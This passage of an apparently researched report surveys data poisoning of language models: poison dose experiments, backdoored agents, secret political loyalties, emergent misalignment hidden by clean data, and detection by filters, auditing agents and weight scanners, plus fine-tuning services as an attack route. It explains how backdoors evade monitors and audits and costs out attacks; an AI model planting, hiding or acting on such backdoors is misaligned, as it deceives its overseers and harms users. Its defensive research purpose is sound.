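| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
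|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Average success rose with model size, but the three runs behind each average varied widely, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string. The trend covers only small models, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to leading models is a guess.

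The attack became much weaker at lower doses. With the rare string, the largest model's success rate in 32 attempts was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, with one run per rate. The lowest of these rates still amounted to 2,500 documents. With 250 documents, the final success rate was zero in all five combinations of model size and trigger tested.

This doesn't contradict the result of Souly and colleagues. The agent study's documents were shorter, about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain only an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. But even 2,500 of them, which contain slightly more text than the earlier study's 250, had almost no effect. It probably matters more that reproducing a specific command is harder than producing gibberish, and that Hu and colleagues measured success after three stages of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues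 measured the gibberish during pretraining.

The low-dose runs are too noisy to settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for agents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. The number of poisoned documents was the same for all three, and their share fell steadily because the larger models trained on more data, so neither explains the pattern.

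### Count or share

A simple model of training can explain why count matters in some experiments and share in others. Take all the training inputs of one kind, such as those that contain a certain trigger. Suppose $M$ of them are paired with the attacker's answer and $K$ with some other answer. If the model gives the attacker's answer with probability $p$, these examples contribute

$$-M\ln p-K\ln(1-p)$$

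to the training loss. This is smallest at

$$p=\frac{M}{M+K}.$$

A rare trigger never appears in clean data, so $K=0$ and the loss always pushes $p$ towards 1, however much other data there is. The poison only has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. This fits the results on gibberish, language switching and harmful compliance.

A diffuse preference has no trigger to distinguish it, and clean examples also teach the model which words to choose and which subjects to bring up, so $K$ grows with the clean dataset. If $K=cN$, where $N$ is the number of clean examples and $c$ is a constant, then $p=M/(M+cN)$, which depends only on the ratio of $M$ to $N$. This fits the Phantom Transfer result, in which doubling both the poisoned and the clean examples left the effect unchanged. The clean answers in that experiment didn't criticise the target, but they lacked the poisoned answers'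 faint slant.

The poisoned share of the data also seems the natural measure when the poison does general damage to a model, with no trigger or target. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their pretraining data was corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed $C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ are fitted numbers. In a simple, smooth model of training, the damage grows with $\varepsilon^2$, because the weights shift in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the harm from a small shift away from the best weights grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so this simple model is incomplete.

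The runs in *SilentCall* show that clean data can also teach a model to limit a backdoor to its trigger without removing it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 were that selective. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor therefore needs to include some clean data.

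*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for bad behaviour that starts out spread across many subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, and mixed in varying amounts of harmless conversation. Adding the harmless data could confine the bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. On some questions, the bad behaviour even became less common as the share of insecure code rose. Adding clean data may therefore hide a problem from a developer who tests only ordinary prompts.

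Rarity alone also doesn't guarantee that only the number of examples matters. *Hubble* (2025) inserted the same sensitive passages into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and models with 8 billion parameters memorised them less well from the larger set. Clean text hardly contradicts such passages, so under the simple model above, the extra text should not have diluted them. A model may forget a passage in the long gaps between repetitions, whereas 250 examples of one simple behaviour keep reinforcing it. None of these studies has tested the rarity explanation directly. A direct test would plant the same behaviour with and without a trigger, and in each case vary the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the data.

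### What limits an attacker who can generate text cheaply

When a few hundred examples are enough, the amount of text a language model can write is not the main constraint. Some fine-tuning attacks need only about 50 short answers, which a person could write in a day. A program assembled the gibberish documents from public text and random tokens, so they didn't need a language model. Volume matters more for the agent backdoor, whose 0.1% poison rate corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents.

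Adding more documents may bring little once there are already many. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B learned 40 false facts from generated documents. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed amount of bad training data had more effect when it covered more topics. The result comes from one model, and the aim was to produce general bad behaviour rather than a backdoor. Still, it suggests that a generator is more useful if it can cover many subjects, which is tedious work for a person.

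The form of the examples made a larger difference. In the agent study, with the ordinary string, prose statements of the rule gave the largest model a 92.7% success rate, while staged conversations gave 3.2% at the same poison rate. Phantom Transfer compared 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts with 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended ones. The student named the target more than 50% of the time after training on the first set and less than 20% after training on the second. In both studies, the gain came from people's choice of what the generator should write.

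Getting the text into the training set may be the hardest part. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues added their documents to the training data directly, so the poison did not have to be collected by a web crawler or pass a quality filter. Graf and colleagues criticise earlier work on pretraining for ignoring how data curation affects poison. If only one planted comment in 25 survived curation, for example, an attacker would have to post 6,250 comments to get 250 into the training set. A typical comment is also much shorter than the 1,680-token documents used in the experiments that produced the 250 figure. Quality filters are also designed to remove text like random gibberish. A language model could help by writing poison that reads like an ordinary comment or article, but the attacker would still need sites that accept the posts and leave them up until a crawler collects them.

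## Tests of detection in datasets and in trained models

A defender can still catch poison that survives data collection by filtering individual examples before training, looking for patterns across the dataset, or testing the finished model. Records of origin can show who supplied a suspicious example. Many attack papers pay little attention to these defences. Of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 39 dealt with hiding the poisoned text or the poisoned model from detection, and the other 26 (40%) did not treat this as a topic. In groups that overlap with these, 35 papers dealt with surviving defences and 15 with clean-label poison.

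Papers that do test a defence often choose one that is easy to evade. The most common choice was ONION, which removes words one at a time and checks whether the text becomes more fluent. Nearly all the attacks evaded ONION, so doing so is weak evidence that poisoned data is hard to detect.

### Filters for single examples

Per-example filters, such as ONION, judge each training example alone. STRIP and RAP do this by adding words to an input and checking how a suspect model's output changes. If it barely changes, the input may contain a trigger that overrides the rest of the text. Fendley and colleagues found that triggers based on style or syntax usually defeat all three tools. Machine rewriting is good at producing such triggers, so these filters mainly catch triggers inserted by hand.

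A language model can also read the whole example and judge its content, which works better on poison whose answers are openly slanted or harmful. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested this on conversations that two other language models had written to make a model loyal to a politician. The poisoned conversations were mixed with ordinary ones in three proportions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, then rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

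| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned fell from 71% to 33% because there was less poison to find; the filter wrongly flagged two conversations in each sample. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, but at this error rate a clean dataset would also produce about two flags per hundred conversations. A person could probably tell whether the flags were false by reading those conversations, since the poison openly encourages political violence. The counts are too small to estimate the error rate precisely.

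Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that some harmful datasets consist of examples that are each harmless. Filters that check examples one at a time therefore can't catch every harmful dataset, even in principle.

Pretraining filters face a problem of scale as well. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that removes 99.9% of poison. They assume that the attacker needs 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, to get through. The attacker must then plant

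$$\frac{287{,}000}{1-0.999}=287\text{ million tokens},$$

which is only 0.00029% of the training data. They conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter may not be enough.

The percentage makes the filter look weaker than it is, because the filter has raised the number of documents the attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. A language model can write that many cheaply, but placing them is still the harder part. But the calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same independent chance of passing the filter. An attacker who can test drafts on a similar filter might find a style that nearly always passes, and would then need few extra documents. The example also assumes that 250 documents still suffice for a model with 5 trillion parameters, though the largest model in the original experiment had 13 billion. It ignores false positives too, and a filter that wrongly rejected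 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens.

### Checks on the whole dataset

Poisoned examples often resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the data, because they share a trigger and a purpose. Dataset-level checks look for this similarity. CUBE, the cluster search that You et al. tested, does so in a model's internal activity. The spectral-signature method runs every example through a model and records its activity as a list of numbers, $h_i$. It then finds the direction $v$ along which these lists vary most, and gives each example the score

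$$s_i=\big(v^\top(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over the dataset. If the poison causes much of the variation, poisoned examples get high scores.

Such checks can catch machine-written text that a word filter would pass, as CUBE did with one slang style. But Fendley and colleagues report that CUBE had almost no effect on an attack that combined several triggers, and little effect on a clean-label attack. This suggests that variety helps poison get past filters that look for uniformity, and a generator can easily supply variety. DeBITE, which removes words that are too strongly correlated with one label, worked on clean-label poison in classification, but free-form chatbot answers have no such labels.

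### How the auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent for companies that sell fine-tuning. The agent receives the customer's dataset, the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. It investigates for as long as it likes and then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The company treats every score at or above some threshold as a sign of a malicious job. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, with instructions but no special training. It had up to six tools:

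- viewing training examples, one at a time;
- a summary of the full dataset, for which a smaller model reads 100 examples at a time and reports suspicious ones;
- putting the same question to both models;
- a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which shows how often a model complies;
- a tailored benchmark, in which the agent adds a suspected trigger or other context to those requests;
- running Python code.

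The test set contained eight malicious fine-tuned models and five benign ones. Two of the attacks made a model obey harmful requests when given particular instructions, and two concealed harmful material in encoded text. One hid adversarial data in an ordinary dataset, where it made up 1% of the total. Two used insecure code, one of them with a trigger, and the last used number sequences from a misaligned teacher model. The benign models' training data included general instruction data, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

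The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits across all the experiments. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows how often the agent caught the malicious jobs at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
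| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
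| The same with Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark caught only 19.4% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate because many poisoned models misbehave only when a request contains the right cue. An agent that read the data did slightly better, at 23.1%, but it could look at only some of the examples and could not check whether a suspicious pattern had changed the model. When the agent could also query the model, it could test the guesses it formed from the data. In one audit, it worked out an encoding from a few training examples, wrote a harmful question in it, and got a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, while the original model did not understand the question.

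### Why more tools did not always help

Extra tools also raised the scores of benign jobs. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and the model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully. An agent with better tools is more likely to find such lapses. It may also cause them, since a skilled auditor can eventually get a harmful answer out of a harmless model. The protein data, by contrast, scored high because the agent mistook it for false medical information.

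Chance also has a large effect on the figures in the table. With only 100 benign audits, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm, so the threshold depends on the one or two benign jobs with the highest scores. At that rate, adding Python raises measured detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at a 5% false positive rate it raises it only from 59.5% to 60.1%. The 13-fold increase probably overstates how much Python helped, since the agent used it mostly for encoding and decoding, and sometimes just to pick random examples or write down its thoughts. Some of the figures must be interpolated between thresholds, since 4.2% of 160 audits is not a whole number.

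The 56.2% is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose the best of nine results after testing all nine on the same 13 models. If a company could tolerate no false alarms, the best choice would be the tailored benchmark without the summary, which caught 45.3%.

The agent caught every attack at least once at the 1% rate, but did worst on the number sequences. When it flagged those, it often did so because it took the requests for number-only answers to be part of a jailbreak. The insecure-code attack with a trigger received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned about similar backdoors from its training data, in which case it might do worse on an unfamiliar design.

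In one promising variation, ten agents audited the same job, and an eleventh reviewed their findings and investigated further. With access only to the dataset and the models, this group caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single-agent audit with these tools cost about a dollar and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten or more audits per job would still be affordable.

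None of the eight attacks resembled AutoPoison's brand promotion or AutoBackdoor's everyday trigger phrases. The agent had instructions to look for unsafe behaviour, so it might not consider a model that recommends a burger chain a risk. Egler and colleagues expect that clean-label backdoors and triggers based on meaning could get past the agent. They failed to distract it with irrelevant training data, but think a skilled attacker might succeed.

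### What the detection rate means for human review

Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of them malicious. At the agent's best rates, it would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,990. The chance that a flagged job is malicious is then

$$\frac{0.562\times10}{0.562\times10+0.01\times9{,}990}\approx0.053,$$

or about 1 in 19. The company could not reasonably block flagged jobs automatically, because it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker.

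The same detector is useful for deciding which jobs people should review. It reduces the number from 10,000 to about 106, and its reports include the evidence behind each score, so a reviewer can go straight to the suspicious examples. Four malicious jobs would still get through without review. An attacker who can open new accounts could also resubmit the same data and hope for a different result.

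The number of false alarms is much less certain than the example suggests. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, or 3 to 540 wrongly flagged jobs. Even that range is calculated as if the 100 audits were independent, but they covered only five datasets. Real customers bring far more varied data, and some of it, such as medical or security material, looks alarming but is legitimate.

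Sending flagged jobs to a second agent would help only if the two agents made different mistakes. If a benign dataset has weakened a model's refusals, every competent auditor may flag the job. The human reviewer then has to decide whether the customer meant to weaken them and whether the model is safe to release regardless of intent.

### Audits for secret loyalties

An auditor of a finished model may have no access to its training data. Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows how much harder detection is without that data. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group. The models were trained to behave normally unless a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit one politician, in which case they encouraged the user to act.

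The training set had 60,237 machine-written conversations. Many were near misses, in which the politician or the situation did not match the condition and the model refused. In new conversations that met the condition, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they showed it at most 1% of the time, compared with 19% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained without near misses.

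A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and fixed reply needed fewer than 900 examples in the same set-up, but the narrow loyalty needed the full training set, which was far more text than a person could write. In this case, a language model's speed helped the attacker because it could produce the near misses that kept the loyalty narrow and also made it harder to discover.

The auditors could converse with the models but could not see their weights or training data. They used five fixed techniques, such as asking about loyalties directly, starting a reply for the model to finish, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing in any model, even if they knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. Those who knew the name but not the kind of conversation detected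 the loyalty in at most 5 of 30 replies (17%). Petri, the automated auditor that Draganov and colleagues also used, could not reliably distinguish loyal models from untrained ones unless it was given both the name and the kind of conversation.

Knowing both didn't fully solve the problem. Petri then drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An auditor therefore needs a comparison. When the researchers repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names, the right politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. Searching this way through 100 possible politicians and 20 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations per model.

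The low detection rates partly reflect how fragile the loyalty was. Three further models, trained on mixtures containing 3% to 12.5% poisoned data, showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of conversations resembling the training data, but in only 3 of 300 conversations with Petri. A behaviour that appears so rarely in unfamiliar conversations is hard to audit and less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think someone with better data could make the loyalty more robust, which might also make it easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias much easier to detect, since an evaluator can ask many political questions.

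### Scanners for finished models

An auditor who has the model's weights can search for the trigger or examine the model's internal activity. Both methods showed promise in 2026, mostly on triggers that consist of particular words.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training text. It extracts text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a true false positive rate as high as 20% could produce the same result.

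The memorisation step may fail when the trigger is a topic or a tone, and poison generators are good at writing such triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples drawn from the model was related to the backdoor, and it lacked the tone needed to activate the backdoor.

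In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Their simplest method adds candidate words to about 150 test prompts and ranks each word by how often the bad behaviour follows. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that search for an effective input step by step found general jailbreaks but never the real trigger.

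The ranking result shows only that the method can recognise a trigger once someone has proposed it, because the researchers put the real trigger into the pool along with about 24,000 random word fragments. Testing this pool takes 3.6 million prompts per model, and the number of possible phrases grows rapidly with length. A top ranking can also be uninformative, as in one model where 97% of the random candidates produced the unwanted behaviour too.

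To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. They calculated a number, $\sigma_1$, for how strongly small changes in the input affect the connection between the model's weights and the behaviour in question, such as refusing. A planted trigger should route the computation around that mechanism and make $\sigma_1$ smaller. For a candidate $c$, they used the ratio

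$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without }c)}.$$

Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false triggers and retained nearly all the real ones. However, the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results. If the researchers adjusted the cut-off after seeing the data, it would probably work less well on new models.

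*ToxScreen* also includes a case of machine-written poison with no inserted word. Claude wrote questions and hostile answers about a famous person, and the strongest version of the attack on each model succeeded 55% to 100% of the time. A search through random words will not find this trigger unless the defender already suspects the person. But triggers based on meaning tend to spread to related subjects. A model trained to react to phrases for one US politician also reacted to the names of others, up to 97% of the time, so a defender might notice something wrong even after a close but incorrect guess.

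Another method examines a suspect model without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights alone and used it to rank every word fragment in the model's vocabulary. A piece of the trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the triggers used to test it, which makes the result more convincing. But in adaptive attacks on eight models, which were trained with a penalty against the scan, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first in at least one of the individual parts that the scan examined. The two small models have only a few hundred million parameters, so the method still needs to be tested on a model close to commercial size.

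Monitoring a model's internal activity during use does not require a search for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that could detect, without any information about the trigger, when experimental backdoored models were about to misbehave. They scored a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. They may not work on other model families, or on a backdoor that someone has trained to evade them.

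### Records of origin and the proposals in *AI Integrity*

Records of where data came from help with some poison that leaves no sign in the text. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the web address and collection time of each page, every later change to the data, and the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example. They also recommend storing hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change when the file does. If someone replaces clean data with poison after collection, the hash no longer matches. The same check can reveal that someone has swapped a model's weights.

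Knowing which model wrote an example is useful against subliminal learning, because a developer can give extra scrutiny to text from the model it is about to train. That rule would not stop Phantom Transfer, which works between model families. Records also don't help when the poison was already on a web page when it was collected, since an accurate record would only confirm where the page came from. Suppliers can also lie about which model they used, and Banerjee and Aarne call for research into how suppliers could prove such claims. Records may be most useful after an investigator finds one poisoned example, because the investigator can then trace everything else from the same source.

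*AI Integrity* combines these records with three other kinds of protection: secure computer systems, audits of models throughout training, and restrictions on what a model can do in use. Its simpler suggestions include regularly adding known bad examples to a developer's own data to check that the filters still catch them, and keeping the filters secret to make it harder for an attacker to practise against them. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these protections significantly underdeveloped. They know of no technique for detecting data poisoned through subliminal learning, although Egler and colleagues' agent occasionally flagged it.

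They make four proposals to the US government:

- exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to poison their models;
- voluntary security standards from NIST, with three levels of protection for attackers of different strength;
- a centre where companies and security agencies share information about attacks, with legal protection for companies that report poisoning;
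- research programmes on detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

Exercises that set attackers against defenders would do most to fill the gaps in the evidence, because different people would hide the poison and build the detector. The attackers would start with full access and lose some of it in each round, which would show how much protection a company needs before its defenders start to win. They would work on copies of the training systems to avoid ruining an expensive model. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to run such an exercise for pretraining, where the poison has to survive every later stage of training before anyone can tell whether the attack worked.

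## Commercial fine-tuning services as a route for poison

A company that sells fine-tuning is well placed to run audits because it has the dataset and can compare the model before and after training. However, the data comes from the customer, who uploads a file of examples. The provider may check this file before training a copy of its model on it, and it usually runs the finished model for the customer. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

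### Hostile customers and deceived customers

The attacker is a hostile customer who uploads poisoned data on purpose and then uses the resulting model, typically to get help that the original model would refuse. They control the whole training file, know the trigger if there is one, and can query the finished model as much as they like.

A deceived customer wants an ordinary assistant but trains it on a bought or downloaded dataset that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker supplies the data, needs no account with the provider, and may never see the trained model. The attacker can't stop the customer from mixing in clean data, which weakened the Phantom Transfer attack.

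A provider's checks protect the public from hostile customers and protect deceived customers from poisoned datasets. Asking for identification or a business purpose might deter a hostile customer, but it doesn't help a deceived one, whose identity and purpose are genuine.

Published experiments often blur the distinction between hostile and deceived customers, because the researchers play every role. Li and colleagues uploaded AutoBackdoor's data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as a hostile customer would, and trained GPT-4o-mini to recommend a burger chain. But someone who wants their own chatbot to promote burgers can write that in its system prompt. The attack makes more sense against a deceived customer, who would promote the chain unknowingly.

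*Jailbreak-Tuning*, from July 2025, provides the clearest evidence on hostile customers. It reports that fine-tuning removed the safeguards from models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The harmful examples came from an existing dataset, so the study doesn't test automated generation. It does suggest that a hostile customer who wants a model without refusals may not need to write much training data.

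### Access since 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three stages, according to *Deprecations*, its schedule of retirements. From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. From July 2, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer train new ones. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

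The schedule gives no reason for the closure, but Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI explained it to developers. OpenAI said that its newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning.

The closure stops new poison from entering OpenAI's models this way, but it doesn't remove poison already in them. A fine-tuned model keeps running until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for retirement on October 23, 2026.

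Customers who don't know their training data is poisoned can also take it to another provider. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on a Microsoft blog, invited customers to move their training data to Microsoft's Foundry platform and reuse their OpenAI code. Moving a poisoned file is as easy as moving a clean one, and a fresh base model gives no protection if the customer trains it on the same poisoned file.

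Microsoft has offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's models for longer. According to the same post, existing customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and could run the resulting models until March 31, 2027. New customers had to begin by March 31, 2026. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model. Foundry also offers fine-tuning of open models, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

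Google and Amazon expanded their fine-tuning services in 2026. Google Cloud made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, together with "continuous tuning", which lets a customer further train an already tuned model (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). The November entries for the newer Gemini 4 models do not list fine-tuning.

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lets customers of its AI platform, Bedrock, fine-tune Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, so a hostile customer who fine-tunes it gets a model that is weak by current standards.

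Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, sells Tinker, a service for training open models. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers can send test prompts to a model while it is still training, which helps honest customers notice problems but also lets an attacker check whether the poison is working before training finishes.

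These changes make much of the evidence out of date. The experiments on commercial models in AutoBackdoor, BrieFool, Phantom Transfer and the work of Souly and colleagues all used OpenAI's models, so their success rates may not hold for Gemini 3.8 Flash or Kimi K2. Larger open models generally learned more from the same poison, but the largest one compared had 72 billion parameters.

### What the providers check

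The most detailed public description of a provider's safety checks is Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the models available. Before training, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm in the training data. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused it. After training, a program simulates conversations with the new model. If harmful answers in the same categories are too frequent, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail either check.

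This design works well against a hostile customer who wants a generally harmful model, but it is much less useful for protecting a deceived customer. A dataset that praises a restaurant or a politician contains nothing violent, sexual or hateful, and neither do the answers of a model trained on it. Backdoors are a problem in both cases because a simulated conversation without the trigger may look normal.

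The evaluation stores only its verdict on the finished model and keeps no copy of the training data, which protects the customer's privacy. But if an investigator later finds that a popular dataset was poisoned, Microsoft can't tell from the verdicts which customers trained on it. It would need some other record to warn them.

OpenAI also checked both the data and the trained model. Complaints from its customers show how such checks can go wrong:

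- In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe, although its public moderation model had flagged none of the entries.
- In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was teaching a model to plan data analyses. A dataset that had earlier produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

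*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a different problem with Microsoft's check, which failed a fine-tuning job because the training data included violent examples. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to train a classifier to recognise violence, and it already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models. These individual complaints do not show how often such errors happen, but a provider that tightens its checks will make more of them.

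Google and Amazon have published less about how they check training data. Google Cloud's Gemini 2.5-era tuning guide limits a dataset to 10 million text examples and a gigabyte but describes no check of the content. An attacker who needs only a hundred examples can easily stay within those limits. *Jailbreak-Tuning* reported in 2025 that Amazon's Bedrock and OpenAI moderated fine-tuning but Google's Vertex AI did not. Google may have added a check since.

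Some controls apply to a model's use rather than its training. Since November 11, 2026, Google has let companies that resell access label each end user anonymously, so that it can act against one person without suspending everyone. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), Amazon lets approved businesses relax some content moderation on two Nova models, but controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. A business with a good reason to want fewer refusals can therefore ask for them openly, which should make a fine-tuning file that weakens refusals look more suspicious, at least where such an option exists.

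Thinking Machines Lab keeps the most discretion over whether to monitor its customers. Its *Service Terms of Use* give it the right, "but not the obligation", to review what they do, by machine or by hand. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified versions of the model weights the company releases. A policy of this kind gives the company grounds to object, but no way to detect what someone does with a downloaded copy.

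#### Training without written answers

Reinforcement fine-tuning, a newer kind of service, gives data filters less text to check. The customer supplies prompts and a reward function, which is a program or another model that scores the responses of the model being trained. Amazon extended this service to OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and to Qwen models in February 2026, according to an AWS announcement. In autumn 2026, Google Cloud added a preview version for Gemini to its web console.

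A reward function that covertly favours one company's products could have much the same effect as poisoned answers, though it isn't strictly data poisoning because nobody has altered a training example. A customer could also unknowingly download a reward model that someone has tampered with. The provider would have to inspect how outputs are scored as well as the finished model. Studies of poison generators offer little guidance on this because those generators write training examples.

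### The four parts of an attacker's task

An attack through a fine-tuning service has four parts, which differ considerably depending on whether the attacker is a customer or a supplier who deceives a customer.

| Part | Hostile customer | Supplier of a poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the data | Can often reuse an existing harmful dataset | Needs a dataset that people want to train on |
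| Gaining access | Needs an account and money | Needs customers to find the dataset and trust it |
| Passing checks | Faces the provider's checks | Faces the provider's checks and any by the customer |
| Using the result | Can prompt the model directly | Depends on how the customer uses the model |

#### Writing

Automation clearly makes writing cheaper. How much that lowers the cost of a whole attack depends on the other costs. If writing costs $w$ and the fine-tuning job costs $j$, then reducing $w$ almost to zero makes the attack cheaper by a factor of

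$$\frac{w+j}{j}=1+\frac{w}{j}.$$

Jobs on commercial models cost $50 on average in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. If a person needs five minutes per example, as guessed earlier, and earns $20 an hour, a hundred examples cost about $167 in labor, and automation makes the attack roughly four times cheaper. The jobs took between 1.5 and 4 hours, so automation also makes the attack about three to seven times faster, ignoring the generator's own time. These savings are real but unlikely to determine whether somebody attempts the attack. For a hostile customer who copies an existing dataset, $w$ is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1.

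The supplier of a poisoned dataset saves far more, because the deceived customer pays for the training. Writing 52,000 answers at five minutes each would take more than two years of full-time work. A supplier starting from nothing could hardly do this by hand, but a language model can produce a large, useful dataset with poison spread throughout.

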